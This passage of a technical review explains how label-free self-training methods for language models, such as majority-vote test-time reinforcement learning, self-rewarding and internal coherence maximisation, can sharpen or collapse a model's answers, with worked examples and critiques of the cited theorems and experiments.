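4. A training step makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable.

The next round samples from the updated model and takes a new vote.

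Training uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each reward with the average for the same question. If 20 of the 32 solutions match the pseudo-label, the average reward is 0.625, so the reward for a matching solution is 0.375 above the average and the reward for any other is 0.625 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards and uses the results to weight the update. If all 32 solutions match, every difference is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

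### The effect of one step

He and colleagues derive what an idealised step does to a single question. Let π(y) be the probability of solution y under the current model and r(y) its reward. The step chooses new probabilities π′(y) that maximise

Σ π′(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π′(y)·ln(π′(y)/π(y)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one, and the regularisation strength β sets the penalty on large changes. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one solution to another brings no gain, so r(y) − β·ln(π′(y)/π(y)) must be the same for every y. Therefore π′(y) is proportional to π(y)·e^(r(y)/β).

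Adding up all the solutions that end in the majority answer, a full step changes its probability from p to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The probability of every other answer is divided by the same denominator.

Suppose that a wrong answer to some question has a probability of 40%, the right one has 35%, and various other answers share the remaining 25%. With β = 1, three full steps have these effects:

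| Full steps | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers | pass@8 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 97% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% | 84% | 1.57 |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 56% | 2.32 |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 28% | 3.21 |

If the 40% answer had been correct, the same steps would have raised pass@1 from 40% to 93%.

### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, repeated rounds lead to collapse on the initial majority answer:

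- Majority stability: the vote picks the same answer in every round.
- Effective learning: every update raises the probability of that answer.

The probability p of the majority answer then tends to 1. The remaining probability, 1 − p, is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is about 0.37 when β = 1. Solutions that lead to the majority answer keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

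The second assumption as stated is too weak for the proof. A probability that goes from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on rises in every round but never reaches 50%. In their appendix, He and colleagues therefore assume that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance from p to p′. The factor e^(−1/β) is exact only if every update covers the whole distance. If β = 1 and each update covers a tenth of it, 1 − p eventually shrinks by only about 6% per round.

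They tested the assumptions by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer to each problem never changed. Its share of the samples started between 6% and 16% and was above 98% after 50 steps.

The theorem also requires the penalty to be measured from the current model at each step. If it were measured from the original model instead, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 64% and the right one would keep its 21%. But this protection depends on a large β. When He and colleagues added such a penalty with β = 0.005, it delayed the decline in accuracy by only about 40 steps. At that value, the formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^200, so the penalty barely restrains the model.

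### What more samples can fix

With a limited number of samples, the most common answer may not be the model's most probable one. In the example, if the other answers are widely scattered, the right answer wins a vote among 64 samples about a third of the time. A full step would then raise its probability from 35% to 59%, making it the likely winner of later votes. Chance in the first few rounds can therefore decide which answer becomes dominant.

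In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate errors due to an unlucky sample from errors due to the model's most probable answer being wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ρ, the chance that a vote among m samples disagrees with the more probable answer is at most e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²), which shrinks quickly as m grows.

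The two earlier arithmetic questions show the difference. The model answers 17 × 6 correctly in 60% of tries and 8 + 4 × 5 correctly in 30%.

| Chance that the pseudo-label is wrong | 9 samples | 63 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 | 27% | 5% |
| 8 + 4 × 5 | 90% | over 99.9% |

Taking more samples makes the pseudo-label more reliable for the first question and almost certainly wrong for the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can identify a wrong underlying majority without outside supervision. Their training method updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the strongest version of TTRL in 24 of 30 comparisons. But it can't protect against a wrong answer with a large majority, because such a vote looks reliable.

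### When average accuracy does not fall

Suppose that questions do not influence each other and that the theorem holds for each of them. The model ends up always giving the initial majority answer, so its pass@1 on a question is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Average pass@1 therefore ends at the share of questions whose initial majority is right. Training causes no net loss if

share of questions with a right initial majority ≥ initial average pass@1.

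The two arithmetic questions satisfy this condition, because one of the two majority answers is right (50%) and the initial average is 45%. The condition fails, for example, if a model answers six questions correctly in 45% of tries and four others in 55%, and its wrong answers to each question are all the same. The initial average is then 49%, but only four of the ten majority answers are right, so pass@1 falls to 40%.

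The condition concerns only accuracy at the end of training, and accuracy can fall before then. Suppose that on one question the right answer is the most common at only 10%, because the wrong answers are widely scattered, while on another it has 45% and a single wrong answer has 55%. Average accuracy starts at 27.5% and will eventually reach 50%, but one full step with β = 1 lowers it to 23.2%, because the wrong answer's share on the second question at first grows faster than the right answer's share on the first.

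Guaranteeing that training won't make the model worse on other measures requires much stronger conditions. Once the model gives a single answer to each question, pass@k is the same for every k. For the arithmetic questions, pass@8 falls from 97.1% to 50%. Log loss grows without limit if the model's most frequent answer to even one question is wrong.

Checking the condition requires true answers, but we can instead assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. The majority answer is then right with probability p_max, the largest of the answer probabilities, and the expected initial pass@1 is the sum of the squares of all the answer probabilities. That sum can't exceed p_max, so the condition holds on average.

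Hwang and Hwang (2026) ran an experiment in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that happens to test the prediction. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 128 problems from MATH-500. They used the true answers to select the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially right for half of them. Pass@1 rose from 35.4% to 48.1% after 200 steps of TTRL, close to the predicted limit of 50%.

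### Gains beyond the initial majority

In other experiments, pass@1 rises well above this limit. He and colleagues report that majority votes among 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were right on 37.3% of a set of competition problems. After TTRL, single answers were right 48.9% of the time. For the seven-billion-parameter version, the figures were 50.8% and 68.1%. He and colleagues name AIME 2024 as the benchmark, but the trained scores are identical to those Zuo and colleagues give for AMC, an easier competition.

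If questions did not influence each other, gains this large would require many initial majority answers to change by chance. More likely, training on one question improves the answers to others, so later votes produce better pseudo-labels. Zuo and colleagues found direct evidence of this when Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after training on one benchmark, also improved on the others.

TTRL raised this model's average pass@1 across three mathematics benchmarks and a science one from 31.1% to 54.9%. The paper's main table covers six models on these four benchmarks, and pass@1 fell in only one of the 24 combinations, by 1.4 percentage points. On MATH-500, TTRL performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true answers.

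Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to what they call "lucky hits", where a wrong pseudo-label still produces the right reward. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of rewards were. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, so they usually differed from the pseudo-label and correctly received a reward of 0, even when the pseudo-label was also wrong.

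An update can do harm even when its rewards are highly accurate. Suppose that the right answer has a probability of 4%, the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 5%, and the rest is scattered across other wrong answers. The rewards are 91% accurate, but a full step with β = 1 raises the most common answer to 12.5% and lowers the right answer to 3.7%. Scattered errors slow the harm on that question, and what the model learns from other questions may then reverse it.

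Some of the gains probably come from better-formatted or shorter solutions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500, lower than on the next three levels. Training raised this score to 71.2% and cut the average solution from 2,339 tokens (fragments of text) to 624. Solutions were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have run out of space before giving an answer.

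In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) compared TTRL with their own method, also called CoRE, by training seven models on six benchmarks, three times each. Averaged over the 42 pairs of model and benchmark, pass@1 rose by 20.4 points with TTRL and 21.7 with CoRE. It fell in two pairs with TTRL and in one with CoRE, by at most 2.3 points.

CoRE groups solutions by their final answer, then weighs each group by its size, the similarity of its reasoning and the model's confidence while writing, so a smaller group can win. Without the confidence weights, 8 right solutions beat 24 that share a wrong answer only if their reasoning is about 3.3 times as coherent by CoRE's measure. Adding the weights lowers this threshold if the model is more confident when writing the right solutions than the wrong ones, and raises it if the model is less confident. CoRE therefore assumes that right solutions are coherent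 and confident enough to win, rather than that the majority is right.

The average gains need some caution. On science questions with four options, two of the models scored 3.3% and 10.9% before training, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must often have failed to give a readable answer. Llama-3.1-8B starts at 48.6% on MATH-500 overall but at only 5.9% and 4.8% on the two hardest levels, which contain about half of the problems. To average 48.6%, it would have to get about 96% of the other problems right, which suggests that the starting scores come from different test conditions. These inconsistencies affect the size of the gains more than the comparison between CoRE and TTRL.

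### Decline on large training sets

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics questions, taking each majority vote over eight sampled answers. They tested the model on three sets of competition problems. At first, its accuracy matched or exceeded that of a model trained on the true answers. With more training, the majority-vote reward kept rising but accuracy fell.

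They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Taking more samples per vote made the model collapse sooner. Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer remained stable for a full pass. He and colleagues attribute this to larger votes strengthening the majority signal, which speeds up convergence.

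The timing also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a version of the Qwen model trained further on reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout. Stopping early enough would preserve the gains, but the reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it rises during both the improvement and the decline.

He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems to see what happens to individual questions. These runs rewarded the likelihood of each solution instead of agreement with a vote, but the theory predicts the same sharpening. In 22 runs, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong as the model grew more confident. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

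Training on one problem could still help with another. When the model was trained separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Those two had also improved when the model was trained on each of them alone, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

Training for 600 steps was stable with 32 or 128 questions but led to a decline with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 questions were the same in all three repetitions. In another test, He and colleagues picked 32 questions for which the model's most common answer was initially wrong in almost every case. The model became confident in its wrong answers to those questions, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

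He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the model's divergence from the original was 0.057, about half the divergence after training on 512. Using TTRL on small sets is therefore promising, but the boundary between small and large sets comes from experiments with one model and one source of questions. The update also removed nearly all chance of a right answer to the training questions, so it wasn't safe for those questions even though the model improved on other tests.

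### How questions pull each other towards one answer

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation for the effect of training set size. The questions share parameters, and some of these, such as a general bias towards a particular number, move all the answers in the same direction. A shared parameter receives a training signal from every question, while a parameter specific to one question receives a signal only from that one.

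In Ding's simplest model, every question has two possible answers, A and B, and training rewards the majority answer among three samples. If A has probability p on a question, the average push towards A is p(1 − p)(2p − 1). A is more likely on half of the questions and B on the other half, so their effects on a shared parameter cancel at first.

Now suppose that chance adds a small bias towards A, which raises the log-odds of A by 0.1 on every question. The pushes change as follows:

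| How far each question leans | Push before the bias, either way | Push towards A after | Push towards B after | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.037 | strengthens the bias |
| 90% to 10% | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.076 | weakens the bias |

A bias shared across questions reinforces itself until the model's confidence in its answers reaches about 79%, after which training on the individual questions counteracts it. Training makes the model more confident on every question, so the bias has only a limited time to grow. With N questions, each one receives 1/N of the training signal, so the model takes N times as long to become confident on it, but the growth rate of the shared bias does not depend on N. Above some critical number of questions, the bias therefore grows large enough that the model gives the same answer to all of them.

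That number is roughly 2.6/(λ²·g), where λ is the strength of the shared influence and g is larger when the model starts less confident. For λ = 0.1 and questions that lean 62% to 38%, the formula gives about 510, and simulations gave 536. Ding chose this λ for the simulation, so the fact that these numbers are close to He and colleagues' threshold is not evidence for the theory.

Better evidence comes from a small neural network that compares the sums of two groups of three digits. When Ding built the network so that no parameter could push all answers the same way, it never collapsed. Adding such a parameter back caused collapse, and the risk grew with the parameter's strength.

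But measurements of the network before training did not reliably predict the outcome. The best predictor was right in 71% of cases, and when it was wrong it mostly underestimated the danger. In one setting, the theory predicted that almost no questions would fall in the range where a shared bias can grow, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common overall. This stopped the network from giving the same answer everywhere, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task. The theory can explain why more questions may be dangerous, but it does not give a safe number for a real model.

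### Right answers that disappear

A rising average can also hide losses on particular questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained with TTRL. On 21.6% of the problems across two benchmarks, a model started out able to solve the problem but became less accurate. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

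The weakest model got worse on far more problems than the others did. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's average pass@1 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because its gains on other problems were larger.

Lin and colleagues call the gains "largely an illusion of learning". This seems too strong, since a user who needs one answer benefits when a model's success rate on a problem rises from 60% to 100%. They count any such improvement as sharpening, not learning, so the ratio of 21.6 to 0.7 is a poor measure of how gains compare with losses. It does show that a model can get worse on individual questions even when its average rises.

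On the MATH-500 problems that the Llama model got worse at or never solved, the right answers disappeared early in training. They initially got about 58% of the votes, but almost none by the last third of training, and the model rarely recovered on these problems. Once an answer stops appearing in the samples, rewards can't directly make it more probable.

Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no labels. The share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next usually rises early in training, then drops sharply before pass@1 visibly falls. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while the majority keeps changing, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips some updates on problems that have settled after a contested vote. It raised the Llama model's average pass@1 over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%. Accuracy still fell on 28.0%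 of problems, down from 60.2%, so the method does not guarantee that training won't make the model worse on a given question.

### Exploration preserves answers but not accuracy

Another way to keep right answers in the samples is to reward exploration, meaning anything that spreads probability over more answers. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong such a reward has to be. In their simplest model, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a pull of strength c draws all n answers towards equal probability. There are three cases:

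- If c is below 1/n, one answer always takes over.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the probabilities always become equal.
- In between, the result depends on the starting probabilities.

For ten answers, the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.28. When one answer leads and the other nine are equally likely, preventing collapse requires a pull of 0.18 if the leader has 20% and 0.27 if it has 40%, so collapse is easier to prevent early in training. But in this model, preventing collapse leaves every answer at 10%, including the right one.

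A bonus for rare answers avoids this extreme. Hwang and Hwang give each sample a bonus of b·ln(G/N), where G is the number of samples and N is how many of them have the same answer. Suppose seven of eight samples give the majority answer and one gives another. Each majority sample receives a reward of 1, while the other sample's bonus is larger by b·ln 7. The rare answer therefore gains probability only if b exceeds 1/ln 7, or 0.51. If the bonus is added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, b must exceed about 1.4. In the experiments, the thresholds were between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division, and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after it.

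Hwang and Hwang prove that no bonus of this kind can correct a wrong majority on a single question, under idealised training in which the rewards and the bonus treat all answers alike. For the right answer to overtake the wrong one, their probabilities would first have to become equal. The update would then treat them identically, so they would stay equal. In the earlier example, exploration could keep the right answer near 35%, but the wrong one would remain ahead. Changing the order requires a signal that distinguishes the two, such as the external checks in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or influence from other questions.

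The MATH-500 experiment shows what the bonus costs. Without it, between 66% and 79% of the problems that Hwang and Hwang tracked had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. With a bonus of 0.6 before the division, at most 2% had. The models then compared as follows:

| | Before training | TTRL | TTRL with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| pass@32 | not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
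| Accuracy when a separate model picks from 32 samples | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus preserved many more right answers but eliminated almost all of the gain in pass@1. The untrained model was still the best of the three for someone who can draw 32 samples and use a model to choose among them.

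## Letting the model score or teach itself

Majority voting requires final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays or most proofs. A model can instead score whole responses itself, for example by the probability it assigns them, or learn from a copy of itself that is given extra information. Some of these methods have theorems about them, but most of the theorems concern the model's confidence in its own preferred responses, and those responses may be wrong.

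### Rewarding probable responses

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the observation that language models are often better at judging responses than at writing them. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. A model may therefore have "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling rarely reaches, and training could make it easier to access without adding information.

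The theorems use the simplest possible score, the logarithm of the response's probability under the original model, and cover two update rules. The first draws N responses to each question and fine-tunes the model on the most probable one. The second uses reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. Its ideal result is a model whose probabilities are proportional to π(y)^(1 + 1/β), where π(y) is the original probability of response y. This is equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature, to 0.5 when β = 1.

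Because the score applies to whole responses, it can favour a different answer from the majority vote. Suppose the model has 20 differently worded solutions to 17 × 6 that end in 102, each with a probability of 3%, and four that end in 92, each with a probability of 10%. The majority vote is 102, which has 60% of the total probability. One ideal step with β = 1 squares every probability and rescales the results, which lowers the share of 102 to 31%, and further steps drive it towards zero.

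Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of questions, it gives the original model's most probable response a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of samples this takes depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = average over questions of 1/π(y*),

where y* is the most probable response. Up to constants and logarithms, fine-tuning on the most probable of N responses needs about C·log|Π|/(δε²) samples in total. Here |Π| is the number of models that training could produce, and the proof assumes that one of them matches the best-of-N responses exactly. For a fixed δ, no method that samples and scores the same number of responses to every question can do much better in the worst case. A variant that adapts the number of responses to each question can, because its total grows in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

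To turn this into a guarantee about accuracy, we also need a, the share of questions on which y* is correct. The sharpened model's pass@1 is then at least (1 − δ)(a − ε). With a = 60% and both error terms at 5%, that is 52%, which guarantees an improvement for a model that started at 45% but not for one that started at 55%. Measuring this share requires labels. Huang and colleagues say their framework tacitly assumes that the most probable response is useful.

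They do have evidence for it. When Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a set of competition problems, its correct responses were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones. In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

### Repeating the update

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study what happens when the scoring model changes too. In round t, the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, πₜ. They define the policy condition number,

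κₜ = average over questions of 1/πₜ(yₜ*),

where yₜ* is the current model's most probable response. If that response has a probability of 50% on every question, κₜ is 2. The number can be enormous for long responses. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

Their first theorem concerns a single update based on n samples. For some hard problems, whatever the method, the share of questions on which the new model gives its own most probable response a probability of 1/2 or less is at least about

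√(κ₀·log|Π| / n).

The threshold of 1/2 matters because greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable response if its probability is higher than that.

The main theorem covers T rounds with n samples each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of questions on which the final model gives its most probable response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

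Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its top response on any question, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and the next most likely one. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The term with κ₀ also shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model.

Their definitions don't support this conclusion. The minimum c includes the starting model, so 1/c is at least as large as κ₀. The term that disappears is therefore never larger than the 1/√c term that remains, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A poor starting model still weakens the guarantee because it makes c small. With c = 1%, γ = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples per round, the bound is above 2, which doesn't constrain a probability. Bringing it down to 10% takes about four million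 samples per round. The theorem also assumes that c and γ stay above zero in every round, which is part of the stability it is meant to explain.

A larger problem is that the bound defines success by the final model's confidence in its own most likely response. A model that answers 0 to every question with certainty has a condition number of 1 and never fails by this standard. The theorem guarantees collapse, with nearly all the probability on one response, whether or not that response is right. Huang and colleagues at least fix the target in advance, so someone with labels could check it before training. In Fu and colleagues' setting, exact updates would keep the same response most likely, because raising all the probabilities to the same power preserves their order. But sampling errors can change which response is most likely, and the bound doesn't count this as a failure.

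A model can also fail by the standard of these theorems without getting worse. If training leaves its probabilities unchanged, it still counts as failing wherever its most likely response has a probability of 1/2 or less.

Probability can also be a misleading sign of correctness. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities. The honest solutions scored higher when the researchers instead measured how much solutions to related problems raised one another's probability. The small model scored GPT-5's text rather than its own, so this isn't a direct test of self-scoring, but it suggests assessing several answers together.

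### Coherence across questions

Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The model gives each answer a probability that depends on the answers before it, which might appear in its prompt as worked examples. Highly coherent answers are easy to predict from one another. In information theory, −χ is also the number of bits needed to describe all the answers using the model's probabilities.

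An answer set can be coherent and false. In the running example, the model tends to add before it multiplies, so it gives 8 + 4 × 5 = 60 a probability of 70%. Suppose it makes the same mistake with 2 + 3 × 4, where the correct answer is 14 and the mistake gives 20. It usually applies the same rule to both questions:

| Answers | Joint probability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 20 (both wrong) | 65% | −0.62 |
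| 28 and 14 (both right) | 25% | −2.00 |
| 60 and 14 | 5% | −4.32 |
| 28 and 20 | 5% | −4.32 |

Maximising coherence usefully rules out the mixed answers, but it selects the wrong rule. Training on the result would remove the model's 30% chance of getting each question right. One label would change the outcome, because conditioning on the second answer being 14 raises the probability of 28 from 30% to 83%.

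Qiu and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that pretraining already makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, and that models that reason better detect more conflicts with their other knowledge. For example, asking the model whether multiplication comes before addition might expose the mistake, but only if the model connects that rule with its sums. They leave open whether such signals are enough to identify the truth.

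Checking every possible set of answers is infeasible, so they use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. It repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it while holding all the other answers fixed. Over many steps, this favours coherent sets. Several existing methods are related to it:

- In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides and revise their arguments in response to each other. Qiu and colleagues show that this is Gibbs sampling with two questions.
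- In bootstrapping, a model's earlier answers become examples for later ones. This approximates sampling answer sets in proportion to their joint probability, but not the search for the most coherent set.
- Internal coherence maximisation, or ICM, predicts each answer from all the others, instead of only from the earlier ones.

In the arithmetic example, ICM would choose the same wrong pair, 60 and 20, because the model predicts each of those answers from the other with a probability of 93%, compared with 83% for 28 and 14.

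### The accuracy bound and its labels

Qiu and colleagues' main result, Theorem 5.5, does concern accuracy, but the procedure it covers uses N labelled examples. The procedure picks the set of answers with the highest accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty for low coherence. Suppose there is one true set of answers, and the pretrained model gives it a probability of 2^(−K). K is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, measured in bits. In this case the theorem reduces, up to a vanishing correction, to

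accuracy ≥ 1 − √(2L/N) − K·√(2/(N·L)),

where L = log₂(1/δ) and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. A pretrained model that is closer to the truth has a smaller K, which raises the bound. This is the reason for using a pretrained model to measure coherence.

The theorem applies only when L is much larger than K, which makes the term containing K small. If K = 100, L = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the guaranteed accuracy is 51%. Halving K raises it to only 53%. Setting L to 1,000 also makes δ equal to 2^(−1000), so the theorem is about protecting against extraordinarily unlikely outcomes.

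A companion result, which works at ordinary confidence levels, guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − √((4K + 2L + 2.9)/N). Suppose each of 1,000 true answers has a probability of 93% given the true answers before it, which makes K about 100. With 500 labels and 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy is 9%. Guaranteeing 90% would take about 41,000 labels, many more than there are questions.

Neither bound is relative to a baseline, so accuracy could fall from 95% to 60% and still satisfy a guarantee of 50%. Neither bound guarantees anything without labels. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture about when maximising coherence alone would match the labelled procedure. They also caution that a method that maximises a lower bound is not necessarily the best in practice, since anyone can subtract something from a valid bound and find a method that maximises the new one.

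In their experiment, the researchers used Gibbs sampling with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on sets of 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with the model's current answers as examples in the prompt. In the best setting, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. It also rose on held-out questions, from about 30% to 40%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires labels. An earlier version sometimes settled on a narrow set of poor answers, so the researchers drew half of the new answers using the original prompt. The experiment changed only the examples in the prompt, not the model's weights.

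### Internal coherence maximisation in practice

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced ICM and trained models on the labels it produced. The method labels statements as true or false, such as "this solution is correct". It looks for the labels D that maximise

α·(sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of logical contradictions),

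where α sets the balance between the two parts. The contradictions are simple ones. For example, two solutions with different answers can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a statement, gives it the label that the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck early.

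The contradiction rule prevents the trivial solution of giving every statement the same label, which would make each label easy to predict. Without the rule, the search almost always ended in this solution on Alpaca, a data set of paired responses to user requests.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels and compared them with models trained on other labels:

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
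|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The reference labels are the benchmark's correct answers for the first two tasks and one human judgement per pair for Alpaca. ICM also reached 79.7% accuracy at guessing the gender of blog authors, compared with 80.5% for true labels and an estimated 60% for human annotators.

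The team then used 5,000 response pairs, labelled without human help, to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. An assistant trained with this reward model by reinforcement learning scored about the same on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how well the responses match what that model was trained to reward.

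These results are impressive, but the baseline was weak because the untrained models were often no more accurate than chance. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the gap between an untrained model's accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Bootstrapping with a contradiction rule recovered 83–100% of the same gap. Random labels can't teach a model which answers are right, so much of the improvement must come from making the task and its format clear.

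They also found that the TruthfulQA test leaks label information. Its contradiction rule groups the answers to a question by their true labels, so recognising one obviously false answer can reveal the labels of the others. The 90.9% result was therefore not entirely free of outside labels.

The difference from supervised training became clear with larger training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, training on true labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points. Their unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and any gains were smaller. Some runs collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. They didn't test ICM at this size because it was too expensive. When they reran ICM's original code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled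 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required true labels, which ICM is meant to replace.

### When another feature is easier to find than truth

ICM can find only distinctions that are already prominent to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" one always mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, since nothing about poetry would lead a model to that preference. Anthropic adds in its summary that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because it needs to fit many examples into the prompt.

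A more worrying case is data in which a wrong distinction is more prominent than the right one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several label-free methods on such data, using bootstrapped prompting as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. They took pairs of mathematics solutions and added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution in each pair. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation instead usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing the verb tense by less than two.

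The researchers wanted a set of political statements labelled for factual correctness. Nearly every method, including bootstrapping, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Training a model on such labels would make it better at identifying political leaning, which is the wrong task.

Unbalanced data also caused problems. The team asked two Llama models to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after seeing sets of examples in which 99% or 100% were safe. They measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, which guessing would do half the time. No method that relied on these examples scored above 75%. A classifier trained instead on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one.

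Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no true or false answer, and found that the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. They call the danger in real use "silent" failure, because without labels nobody would notice that the method had found the wrong distinction.

### A teacher that sees a hint

In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), Sick, Hoyer and colleagues remove the human-written questions as well. People supply only a list of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra". One round then works as follows:

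1. The model writes questions on each topic, along with a worked solution and a candidate answer.
2. It solves each question again without seeing the solution, and then solves a paraphrase. A question stays only if both attempts give the candidate answer.
3. The version of the model in training, called the student, tries each question several times. If every try gives the candidate answer, the question is too easy and drops out.
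4. The student writes a response to each remaining question. A second copy, the teacher, reads the same response with the worked solution and candidate answer as a hint. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, moving 5% of the way towards the student's current weights after every training step, so one bad batch has little influence. The final model is the teacher, used without hints.

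The main experiments used two small models from Google's Gemma 4 family. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, general knowledge (MMLU), no thinking | 37.5% | 47.7% |
| E2B, commonsense completion (HellaSwag), no thinking | 48.7% | 56.2% |
| E2B, MMLU, thinking | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| E2B, GSM8K, thinking | 72.7% | 80.9% |
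| E4B, GSM8K, thinking | 84.4% | 93.0% |

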